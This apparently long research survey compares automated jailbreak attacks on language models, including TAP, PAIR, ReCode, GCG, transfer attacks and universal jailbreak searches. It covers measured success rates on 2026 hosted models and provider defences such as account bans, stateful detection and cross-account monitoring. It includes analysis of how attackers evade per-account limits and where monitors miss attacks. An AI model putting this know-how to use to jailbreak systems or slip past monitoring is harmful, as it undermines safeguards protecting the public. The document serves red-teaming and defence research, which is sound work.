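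The choice of judge may have affected the attacks differently. On GPT-oss 20B, TAP reached a 60% success rate within 20 calls according to GPT-4o, but only 56% within 100 calls according to Llama Guard 4. A larger budget can't lower the success rate of the same run, so the difference must come from the judge or from variation between runs.

ReCode's lead is large on GPT-5 and Gemini but uncertain on Claude. He et al. also had GPT-4o rate answer quality from 0 to 1, including the final answer to each failed request. On Claude, TAP averaged 0.58 and ReCode 0.46, although ReCode had the higher success rate. ReCode also had an advantage because its developers designed it after seeing which attacks did well in the first experiment.

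Including failed requests, ReCode made about 8.5 target calls per success on GPT-5 and more than 30 on Claude. The interface the researchers used to reach Claude marked 40.4% of ReCode's calls as filtered, and those calls still counted towards the budget.

### A longer search and a stricter standard

*ContextualJailbreak* gives budget curves for its evolutionary search over invented conversations. Each attempt makes at most one target call, because the program sends the whole conversation at once. The paper's "ASR@4" refers to a harm score of at least 4 out of 5 from the judge, not a budget of four calls.

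The table shows the share of 50 HarmBench requests that reached each standard.

| Target | Score of 4 or 5, 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | Score of 5, 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 88% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96% | 100% | 100% | 36% | 68% | 90% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 76% | 96% | 100% | 48% | 78% | 90% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 40% | 74% | 90% | 28% | 46% | 72% |

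With ten attempts, Llama 3.1 70B looks easier to break than GPT-oss 20B if a judge's score of 4 counts as success, but harder if only a 5 does. With 100 attempts, the two models are equal at both thresholds. The budget and the success threshold can therefore change the ranking of targets as well as attacks.

On GPT-oss 120B, the share with a score of 5 rose by 26 percentage points between 50 and 100 attempts, more than the 18 points it gained between 10 and 50. A test that stopped at 50 would have missed a large part of the risk. The researchers' conclusion that attempts beyond 50 bring limited benefit holds for the easier targets at the lower standard, where success is already close to 100%.

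These rates may be somewhat high because the same judge guided the search and scored the results. A search can find answers that one judge accepts but another would reject.

### Counting computation instead of calls

Target calls measure how much an attacker exposes to the provider, but they leave out most of the work in a transfer attack. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, instead count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps in a computation. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about

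2 × N × L FLOPs

A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 7 trillion FLOPs (7 TFLOPs) to process 500 tokens. For an attack with fixed templates, the researchers add up the computation of the target and the judge. For PAIR, they also include the computation of its attacker model. In their version of GCG, each step tests 128 possible changes and computes a gradient, which together take about as much computation as 131 runs of the model on the prompt.

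Changing the measure can reverse a ranking. These are the results for Qwen3 4B, an open-weight model, on HarmBench requests:

| Measure | Fixed templates | PAIR | Better attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within 10 target calls | 86% | 98% | PAIR |
| Average computation to reach 50% success | 21.2 TFLOPs | 31.3 TFLOPs | Fixed templates |

The two measures describe different parts of the search, so the attacker model's cost may not explain the whole reversal. The templates may also start faster. PAIR's 98% is probably too high, because the judge saw PAIR's rewritten prompt instead of the original request. In one published example, PAIR turned a request for help downloading pirated files undetected into a question about sharing open-source software, and the judge counted the harmless answer as a success.

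GCG needed much more computation than either attack. On Qwen2.5 7B, it took about 400 TFLOPs to reach 50%, compared with 39 for PAIR and 23 for the templates. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) also compared four kinds of attack by computation, and found that those based on prompting a model tended to be more efficient than those based on numerical optimisation.

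This difference may matter little to a determined attacker. Ehghaghi and colleagues' GCG runs took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. They stopped each search after only ten steps. The usual several hundred would take much longer, but the attacker could still run every step without contacting the target.

Total computation is also a flawed measure of effort because it can depend heavily on the experimenters' choice of judge. Templates took 8.2 TFLOPs to reach 50% on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters. By the researchers' formula, even ten responses from that model would take only about 3 TFLOPs, so most of the total must have come from the judge.

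FLOPs can't be calculated exactly for a hosted model whose size is secret. Attacks that use equal computation can also differ greatly in their exposure to the provider, according to He and colleagues. The provider runs the target and the attacker pays by the token, so a FLOP used on the target doesn't have the same price or risk as one used on a private computer. Ehghaghi and colleagues would reply that attacks with the same number of calls can take very different amounts of effort, which is also true. Reporting computation and calls separately avoids having to convert one into the other.

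### Query-only and transfer attacks in the same study

HarmBench (2024) is the closest precedent for a direct comparison. It tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, and included both transferred GCG suffixes and query-only attacks on hosted models. It used the same requests, response length and method of judging for every attack. No attack worked well on every model, and no defence stopped every attack.

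HarmBench's success rate is the share of finished prompts that work, regardless of how many target calls the search made to find them. A GCG suffix computed on a surrogate therefore counts the same as a PAIR prompt that took dozens of target calls. The hosted models in the study are also nearly three years old.

Later studies cover only parts of the comparison. Fang and colleagues tested newer models but left out attacks that need gradients. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested whether GCG suffixes from a surrogate transfer to Qwen3 8B, which stood in for a hosted target. The suffixes succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. They reported no PAIR or template results for that target. They also named the surrogate as Tulu 3 8B when describing the experiment but as Qwen2.5 0.5B in the results, so it is unclear how strong the surrogate was.

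*ContextualJailbreak* and the study by He and colleagues both tested the hosted models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so their results can be roughly compared. In *ContextualJailbreak*, the 40 conversations transferred from GPT-oss 120B received a harm score of at least 4 on 70% of attempts against GPT-5 and 15% against Claude. In the study by He and colleagues, TAP succeeded within 20 calls on 50% of requests to GPT-5 and 43% of requests to Claude. Transfer appears to work better than query-only search on GPT-5 but worse on Claude.

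This difference may come from how the methods were tested. The conversations had been selected because they succeeded on a surrogate model from GPT-5's developer, while TAP was tested on every request. The judges and requests also differed. None of these studies compares query-only and transfer attacks on current hosted models with the same number of calls to the target.

### What a matched test would need

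The cleanest design would run the same search algorithm, TAP, with the same attacker model in two versions. The query-only version would refine prompts using the hosted target's replies, while the transfer version would use a surrogate's replies and send only finished prompts to the target. The main difference would then be the source of the feedback. GCG suffixes and hybrid attacks could be added to the comparison.

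Both versions should have the same budget of B target calls per request. The transfer attack would prepare B different prompts, since a single prompt would leave the rest of its budget unused, and fix their order before the first call. Results at 1, 5, 20 and 100 calls would show whether transfer is useful only at the start. For a hybrid attack, sending the same prompts in random order would show how much the surrogate's ranking helps.

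The researchers should report offline computation separately. If a universal attack takes U hours to prepare and each of m requests needs another R hours, the offline time per request is

U / m + R

With U = 50 and R = 0.1, this comes to 5.1 hours per request for an attacker with ten requests and 0.15 hours for one with 1,000. A single average would not show how much the time per request depends on the number of requests.

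A fair comparison also uses the same requests and the same final judge for every attack. That judge should see the original request, so that a harmless answer to a rewritten question doesn't count as a success, and it should be different from any judge that guides a search. People who don't know which attack produced an answer should check each apparent success before the search stops, so that a false success doesn't end it early.

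With independent samples, detecting a difference between success rates of 45% and 55% with 80% power takes about 390 requests per attack. He and colleagues used 100 on the newer hosted models. Testing both attacks on the same requests would reduce the number needed if the same requests tend to be hard for both.

Hosted models and their filters can change during an experiment, so researchers should run the attacks over the same period and in random order. Each attack also needs its own account, because one attack's queries could otherwise lead the provider to block another's.

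## How do the leading hosted models hold up in 2026?

The best-defended hosted models of 2026 resist most automated jailbreaks, but how secure they look depends heavily on what a study counts. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco) recorded more than 3,000 harmful answers from three Claude models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) looked for universal jailbreaks instead, and none of its 1,500 attacks worked as one on two of the same Claude models. More than 200 did on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than 400 did on Grok 4.5.

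### Attacks tailored to each request

Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), tested Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The attacker saw only the text each model returned. The 7,826 harmful requests covered ten categories, from cybersecurity and child safety to copyright and financial advice, so some were much less dangerous than others.

An uncensored open-weight model generated the attack prompts, and a scorer flagged apparent successes during each attack. A flagged response counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five models from different companies then classified it as harmful.

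| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (part of the requests) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

In one-shot persuasion, the attacker model rewrites the request once, for example with an appeal to authority, and gets no feedback from the target. The fixed disguises include encodings, ciphers and stock role-play. Franco sent every request in six of these forms, for a total of 46,956 attempts per model. Of these, 80 succeeded on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5. Even if each success came from a different request, an attacker who tried all six forms would succeed on about 1% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 0.2% to Fable 5.

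The models are much weaker on some topics than their averages suggest. With TAP and persuasion combined, requests about developing software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on either Fable model. Requests about psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time on Fable 5.1, the highest rate for any topic. Fable 5 had the lowest overall rate but did worst of the three on misinformation, at 21.7%.

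### Why so many attacks succeed early

The first of TAP's three rounds, which makes up to three calls, produced just over half of its successes on both models (247 of 477 on Fable 5 and 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1). These totals don't match the 393 and 685 successes behind the rates in the table, so they may come from an earlier round of judging.

About half of TAP's successes came from first-round prompts, which the attacker model writes before it receives any reply from the target. Those successes therefore did not depend on feedback, although the study attributes most of the remaining risk to attacks that adapt.

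The style of the opening prompt seems to matter too. On Fable 5, TAP's first round succeeded on 3.2% of requests, compared with 0.42% for one-shot persuasion. On Fable 5.1, one-shot persuasion did better, succeeding on 7.63% of requests compared with 4.7% for TAP's first round.

No search in Franco's study went past the third round, so the conclusion that extra steps gain the attacker little has support only for the second and third rounds. In *ContextualJailbreak*, the share of fully harmful answers from GPT-oss 120B was still rising between 50 and 100 attempts.

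### Prompts that got no answer

The three models differed greatly in how often they returned any text at all. Across TAP and persuasion, Opus 4.8 answered 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 answered 76.4% and Fable 5 answered only 56.1%. An empty response can't be harmful, so Franco also calculated the success rates for answered attempts alone:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
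| TAP, answered attempts | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 disappears under TAP, but the large differences under persuasion remain. Franco therefore argues that the models differ mainly in how well they resist persuasion, and that Fable 5 did well against TAP largely because it often failed to reply.

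For an attacker, though, an empty response is as useless as a refusal, so the rates for all attempts are the better measure of risk. Some of the empty responses may have come from safeguard classifiers, and excluding those would leave part of the defence out of the test. The answered attempts also differ between models. If Fable 5 gave no reply to the most blatant prompts, the ones it did answer would be better disguised, and 9.74% would overstate how easily it can be jailbroken.

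### Is Fable 5.1 weaker than Fable 5?

Both attacks succeeded more often on Fable 5.1, even though it is the newer model. This may be partly because Franco attacked it with the newer Qwen3.8-27B, after using a version of Qwen3-32B against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

Franco argues that a stronger attacker model should help every kind of attack about equally, whereas persuasion's success rate rose 18-fold and TAP's rose less than twofold. This argument is weak because a stronger attacker model could help persuasion most. Panfilov and colleagues found that attacking ability was most closely related to scores in social sciences such as psychology.

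The child safety results are more convincing evidence that the target itself changed. TAP's success rate on those requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, and a stronger attacker model shouldn't lower the success rate. But this drop doesn't show how much of the increase in persuasion comes from the target. Running the newer attacker model against Fable 5 would settle this, and Franco has not done so.

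The TAP comparison is also weakened by a change of scorer. Qwen3.7 Max scored the replies during the search on Fable 5, but the attacker model scored them itself on Fable 5.1. The panel later confirmed 59.9% of the apparent successes on Fable 5 and 93.8% of those on Fable 5.1. TAP stops when it finds an apparent success, so about 260 searches on Fable 5 must have stopped at a false one. If all of those had gone on to find a real jailbreak, the success rate on Fable 5 would have been 8.4%, close to the 8.75% on Fable 5.1. That assumption is extreme, but the change of scorer could explain much of the gap.

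False successes probably held PAIR back even more. Only 15.5% of its apparent successes on Opus 4.8 were confirmed, which implies that about half of all its attempts on that model ended at an apparent success, usually a false one. With a more accurate scorer, PAIR might have done much better than 7.66%.

### How the judges affect the rates

The first version of the study used three judges, one of which confirmed 99% to 100% of the apparent successes it saw. The new panel is stricter, which lowered the success rates. The strongest attack on Opus 4.8 now succeeds 8.52% of the time, but the revised text still contains the figure "89% resisted", which implies a success rate of about 11%. That figure is probably left over from the first version.

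The five new judges also disagree with one another. GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% of all apparent successes, while Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed only 20.0%. Because Gemini confirms so few, a response usually needs votes from all four other judges to count as a success. The next table shows how the combined success rate for TAP and persuasion changes with the number of votes required.

| Target | One vote | Three votes | Four votes | All five votes |
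|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest attack success rate, however many judges must agree that an attack succeeded. Opus 4.8 looks slightly weaker than Fable 5.1 if one judge's vote is enough, but three times as strong if the judges must be unanimous.

Nobody has checked a large sample of these judgments by hand. In a small sample of unanimous verdicts on Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the responses opened with something like a refusal or a warning, and most of those then supplied the information anyway. A judge that reads only the first lines would miss these successes. The true rates could be higher than the published ones, because the panel saw only the responses the scorer had already marked as successes.

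### The search for universal jailbreaks

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI studied how easily an attacker could find one reusable attack. They collected 67 known techniques, mostly from public sources, including fictional framings, invented earlier turns, encodings and scripted follow-up questions. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced human tester put together another 500.

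They used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Running everything on every request would have cost too much, so each combination went through three stages:

1. The researchers tried it on eight requests per domain and kept it for a domain if at least four succeeded.
2. They tried it on 24 other requests from that domain and again required half to succeed.
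3. They ran it on all 72 requests, and it counted as a universal jailbreak if at least 75% succeeded.

The table gives the number that were universal in at least one domain in July 2026.

| Target | Of 1,000 random combinations | Of 500 expert combinations | Average cost, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
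| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, tested two weeks earlier, also withstood every attack. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the first stage ran at a medium reasoning setting, which should have helped the attacks because Timm and colleagues expect models to be easier to jailbreak when they reason less.

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% of the expert's and 2% of the random ones were. The expert did not tailor the combinations to any particular model. Both sets did best on the same models and domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

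The counts are probably too low, because the automatic judges missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks in a check against human labels, while counting only 2.3% of failed attempts as successes. At those error rates, an attack that works on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold.

### What the cost estimates mean

The average cost is the total amount spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. At $58 each, the 63 found on Grok 4.5 cost about $3,700 in total. Testing random combinations in the first stage alone took 40,000 attempts per model, or about 635 per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and 2,200 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is far more calls to the target than TAP makes for one request, but the attacker can reuse each universal jailbreak across a whole domain.

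The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and they are higher under the paper's more elaborate calculation. That calculation assumes the attacker tests combinations one at a time, confirms the promising ones on about 100 requests and stops at the first that passes. It also adds a penalty if the successful combinations are near-copies of one another. The resulting cost per domain is $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding biology, where the tests found no universal jailbreak on either model.

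FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the average cost of cyberattacks on Grok 4.5 and calls cyberattacks the model's weakest domain. But by the more elaborate estimate, they are the most expensive of the four domains in which it broke. The announcement also describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but the paper found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. The ranking of the models is more reliable because it stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

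For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the paper gives a lower limit of about $14,000. The reasoning starts from the number of failures. If a share p of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in n random draws would be

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent draw has probability p of finding a universal jailbreak, the chance that n draws all fail is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 failures, an attacker can therefore be 95% confident that p is below 0.3%, so finding a universal jailbreak would take more than 330 draws on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each combination gives a minimum for the average cost of finding one.

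Initially testing each combination on just a few requests cut the typical estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro from $3,300 to $393, but barely changed the $14,000 limit. An economical attacker might therefore reach the same level of confidence for less.

More importantly, the limit applies only to random draws from this set of combinations. Timm and colleagues excluded every method that repeatedly queries the target and changes the prompt in response, including PAIR, TAP and Boundary Point Jailbreaking. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust targets, where fixed attacks stop making progress, but running them on this scale would have been too expensive. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that recycled public techniques no longer work on these models in the most dangerous domains, but weak evidence that the models would resist an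 attacker who adapts.

### The newest models

OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan collects the attacks through public competitions, and they include both single prompts and longer conversations.

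| Target | Report date | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | 5.7% | 6.2% |

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, at least one of ten attempts at a chemical request would succeed about 13% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 44% of the time on Gemini 4 Neon. The real figures are probably lower, because some requests are much harder than others and keep failing.

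In Gray Swan's competition of 16 to 27 November, people attacked 24 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Many people can still succeed when the rate per attempt is this low. In a Gray Swan tally covering 26 models, 2.8% of 5.7 million messages succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, broke a model at least once.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a result can depend on which safeguards are switched on. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested whether the model would help evade companies' screening of synthetic DNA orders. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, although some of its other replies swapped the dangerous input for a harmless one. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every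 request in the same condition.

After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. The versions with full production safeguards had refused every request throughout. SecureBio did not search for a jailbreak in these tests, so the 100% refusal rate does not measure resistance to one. It does show that an ordinary test of the finished product could not have revealed the underlying weakness, which would have mattered to any attacker who got past the classifiers.

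*Toward a safer future* (2026), by the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, introduced another measure, the Safety Index, on 1 December. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. Only one of its five tests was built to check whether models still refuse harmful requests when common jailbreak techniques are used.

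A combined score of this kind can't be read as a jailbreak rate. Suppose refusals of harmful requests count twice as much as answers to harmless ones. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones scores 89.3. A model that refuses 92% and answers 85% scores 89.7, although it lets through eight times as many harmful requests.

For the index, Artificial Analysis tests hosted models through their developers' own APIs, where safeguard classifiers may be running, and runs open-weight models without them. A motivated attacker would face the same conditions, but a higher score for a hosted model doesn't show that the model itself has better safety training.

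Neither Franco nor Timm and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.2, and it is not among the newest models in Gray Swan's reports. Results on earlier Claude models are a poor guide to it, because Fable 5 and 5.1 differed so much from each other.

### Why one model can look both weak and strong

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 broke hundreds of times in Franco's study and never in FAR.AI's. The studies counted different things:

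| Source | What counts as a success | Harms | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franco | A harmful answer to one request | Ten broad categories | Some adapt to the target's replies |
| Timm and colleagues | One attack that works on 75% of a domain's requests | Weapons and cyberattacks | Fixed |
| Gray Swan | One successful attempt | Chemical and biological weapons | Collected from competitions |

A model can be easy to jailbreak on individual requests and still have no universal jailbreak. Suppose an attacker has 20 prompts and each works on a different 5% of requests. Together they cover every request, but none comes near the 75% threshold. TAP and PAIR write new prompts for each request, so they can succeed on many requests without producing a reusable attack.

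The choice of harms explains part of the difference for Fable 5. Developers concentrate their strongest safeguards on weapons and cyberattacks, while Franco's list includes many requests outside those areas. TAP succeeded on only 0.6% of cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 and persuasion on none, so both studies found the model hard to break in that area.

This explanation doesn't work for Opus 4.8. TAP succeeded on 11.4% of the cybersecurity requests and PAIR on 18.5%, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. The higher threshold and the ban on adaptive attacks are more likely reasons for the difference. FAR.AI's requests may also have been harder, since half of them required specific technical detail.

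The two studies gave similar results where their attacks were most alike. Franco's fixed disguises and FAR.AI's fixed combinations almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. But fixed attacks still work on two other leading models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Even among attacks on single requests, the choice of attack can change which model looks safer. In He and colleagues' tests with 20 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked safer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 against TAP but much weaker against ReCode.

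## Can providers detect and stop the search?

A provider can see every prompt an attacker sends to its model, so a long search for a jailbreak is easy to notice. Closing an account after a few flagged prompts can end most searches before they succeed. This works much less well against attackers who can open new accounts. Monitoring across accounts can help, but in published tests it has missed many attacks or interrupted many harmless users.

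### The trace that a search leaves

In a query-only attack, the provider receives every failed attempt. A failed TAP search limited to 24 calls can send that many prompts asking for the same harmful information, and the model refuses most or all of them. Best-of-N sends up to thousands of near-copies of one request, and the logprob search changes only a few tokens between prompts. Ordinary users also reword refused requests, but few are likely to do so dozens of times.

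Providers have several ways to respond:

| Control | What the provider looks at | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Number of requests per minute or day | Treats attackers and busy customers alike |
| Per-query classifier | One exchange | Ignores earlier attempts |
| Account action (a warning, restriction or ban) | Flags on one account | The attacker can open another account |
| Stateful detection | A query together with earlier ones from the same user or group | Similar harmless queries can cause false alarms |

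A rate limit alone does little to stop short searches. At 60 calls a minute, a TAP search of 24 calls takes less than half a minute, and even 10,000 calls take less than three hours. A limit low enough to stop TAP would also stop much of the software that depends on the model.

### How many flags before a ban?

Suppose that a provider closes an account at its k-th flag. Each query has a chance s of getting a harmful answer without a flag, and a chance f of drawing a flag. Other queries, such as refusals that draw no flag, don't affect the outcome. The attacker fails only if k flags come before the first success, so the chance of succeeding before the account closes is

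P = 1 − (f / (s + f))^k

With s = 1% and f = 50%, the attacker succeeds about 2% of the time if the provider closes the account at the first flag, and 18% of the time if the provider closes it at the tenth.

A strict limit also affects harmless users. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ flagged 0.05% of production traffic. The last column of this table applies that rate to a harmless user who sends 1,000 requests, while the other columns keep s at 1%.

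| Account closes at | Attacker succeeds, f = 50% | f = 10% | f = 1% | Harmless user loses the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flag | 2% | 9% | 50% | 39% |
| Third flag | 6% | 25% | 88% | 1.4% |
| Tenth flag | 18% | 61% | 99.9% | Almost never |

Closing accounts at the third flag instead of the first spares nearly all harmless users, and the attacker still has only a 6% chance of success if the classifier flags half of the attempts. If it flags only 1% of them, none of these limits offers much protection.

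The model assumes that s and f stay constant, that queries are independent and that the provider acts at once. But PAIR and TAP use the target's replies to refine later prompts, so s can rise during a search. A provider that reviews flags later may close the account only after the attacker has the answer. False alarms also cluster among certain users, such as biologists, who are more likely than most people to ask about pathogens. The 1.4% is an average over users with very different risks of a false alarm.

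New accounts weaken the limit because each one starts with no flags. In the model, an attacker has an 18% chance of success with one account that gets ten flags. Ten such accounts are equivalent to one account with 100 flags and raise the chance to 86%. On average, an attacker would need between five and six accounts for one success if accounts close at the tenth flag, and 51 if they close at the first.

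The limit therefore makes an attack harder, but how much harder depends on how difficult it is to get accounts. Some groups get them in bulk. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites an Anthropic report of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that collected answers from Anthropic's models to train other models. Providers try to link such accounts through network, payment and device data, but a determined attacker can hide those connections.

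### Stateful detection began with images

Stateful detection uses the history of queries as evidence. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, developed it to protect image classifiers. Someone trying to make a classifier mislabel a picture often sends thousands of slightly altered copies and watches how the label changes. The detector looks for these copies in four steps:

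1. A neural network called an encoder turns each image into a list of 256 numbers. Its training makes the lists similar for images that look alike, even if one is brighter or slightly rotated.
2. The provider stores each user's lists for a limited time.
3. For each new image, the program finds the 50 most similar earlier images from the same user and averages their distances from the new one.
4. If the average is below a threshold, the program reports an attack and clears the stored history. The provider can then ban the user.

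The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images, sent in random order, would cause a false alarm. Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one triggered an average of 288 detections per altered image and the other 6,377. If the attacker loses an account with every detection, the attacks become very expensive.

Both averages are one detection per 51 queries, about the fastest possible rate for a detector that needs 50 earlier images. Many jailbreak searches are too short for repeated detection at this rate. PAIR's original budget, for example, was 60 calls, so a detector with the same settings would rarely catch it more than once.

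*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) made detection faster and less dependent on accounts. It compares each image with recent images from all users, so switching accounts doesn't help the attacker. It first rounds the pixel values, then converts every short run of neighbouring pixels into a hash, a number that doesn't reveal the original pixels. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint and rejects the image if more than 25 match an earlier fingerprint. People had already used similar fingerprints to find plagiarism and spam in text.

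Blacklight detected all five attacks tested on four image classifiers, and it detected four of the attacks within an average of two to seven queries. When it rejected the suspicious images, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Its false-alarm rate was below 0.1%. In the Blacklight paper's tests, Chen and colleagues' image detector caught fewer than 2% of individual attack queries, and attackers who continued after each detection succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

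The provider can clear Blacklight's stored fingerprints about once a day to save space. Even if an attacker waited for each reset, the fastest attack would take about three years. Jailbreak searches can need far fewer queries, so a provider that fingerprinted prompts this way would have to store them longer.

### The cost of false alarms

Blacklight can catch more attacks if it requires fewer matching hashes, but it also rejects more harmless images. When Li and colleagues lowered the threshold from 25 hashes to 15, detection of one attack that made unusually large changes rose from 40% to 95%, and the false-alarm rate rose from about zero to 0.74%.

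Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved that a trade-off of this kind applies to a broad class of detectors. In their simplest example, the detector sorts queries into bins and treats two queries in the same bin as part of an attack. Let F be the false-alarm rate, and c the chance that the attacker's random change moves a query from the centre of its bin into another bin. The chance D of detecting one altered query is then limited by

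D ≤ 1 − c × (1 − F)

If c is 30%, accepting 100 times as many false alarms, by raising F from 0.1% to 10%, raises the highest possible detection rate only from 70% to 73%. Larger changes to the query increase c and lower this limit. The researchers found the same pattern when they tested Blacklight and a similar detector on large image collections.

False-alarm rates measured on such collections may be too low, because real users can send many similar images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera. Later research also found weaknesses in the detectors themselves, as the title of *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) indicates.

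### Tracking a user's prompts

An attacker can change nearly every word of a jailbreak prompt and still request the same thing, whereas an altered image has to look like the original. Detectors for language models therefore need to compare the meaning of prompts, and most also estimate how harmful each prompt is.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and has a language model judge them together. A user therefore can't push a harmful prompt out of the record by sending many harmless ones, as they could if the detector kept only the latest prompts.

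The researchers measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Adding the history raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model trained for the task. Large numbers of harmless queries could still increase the false-alarm rate of every classifier tested.

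These results are for attacks that split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. Ordinary jailbreaks should be easier to detect, because each prompt usually contains the whole harmful request in some form. When Llama Guard classified single prompts, its AUC was 0.71 for jailbreaks and 0.60 for the split-up questions. After further training on examples of the attacks, its AUCs rose to 0.89 and 0.76.

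### Monitoring across accounts

Records kept for each user are of little help when the attacker changes accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that compares conversations from all users while they are still in progress:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The program turns the conversation into a vector that represents its meaning, and adds it to the closest group of earlier conversations. If none is close enough, it starts a new group.
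3. If the request looks suspicious or its group has collected enough suspicious material, a second language model reads the related conversations together.
4. That model decides whether to allow the request.

The second model makes the system slower, but about 99% of requests see almost no extra delay.

The main test used hacking tasks that an AI system had divided among several accounts. The researchers hid these attacks among harmless conversations and compared the new monitor with one that examines only one conversation at a time.

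| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Monitoring across accounts helped, but the false-alarm rates are high for a large service. At 1.47%, a provider would interrupt 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. Attacks are probably much rarer in real traffic than in these tests, and the monitor's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew.

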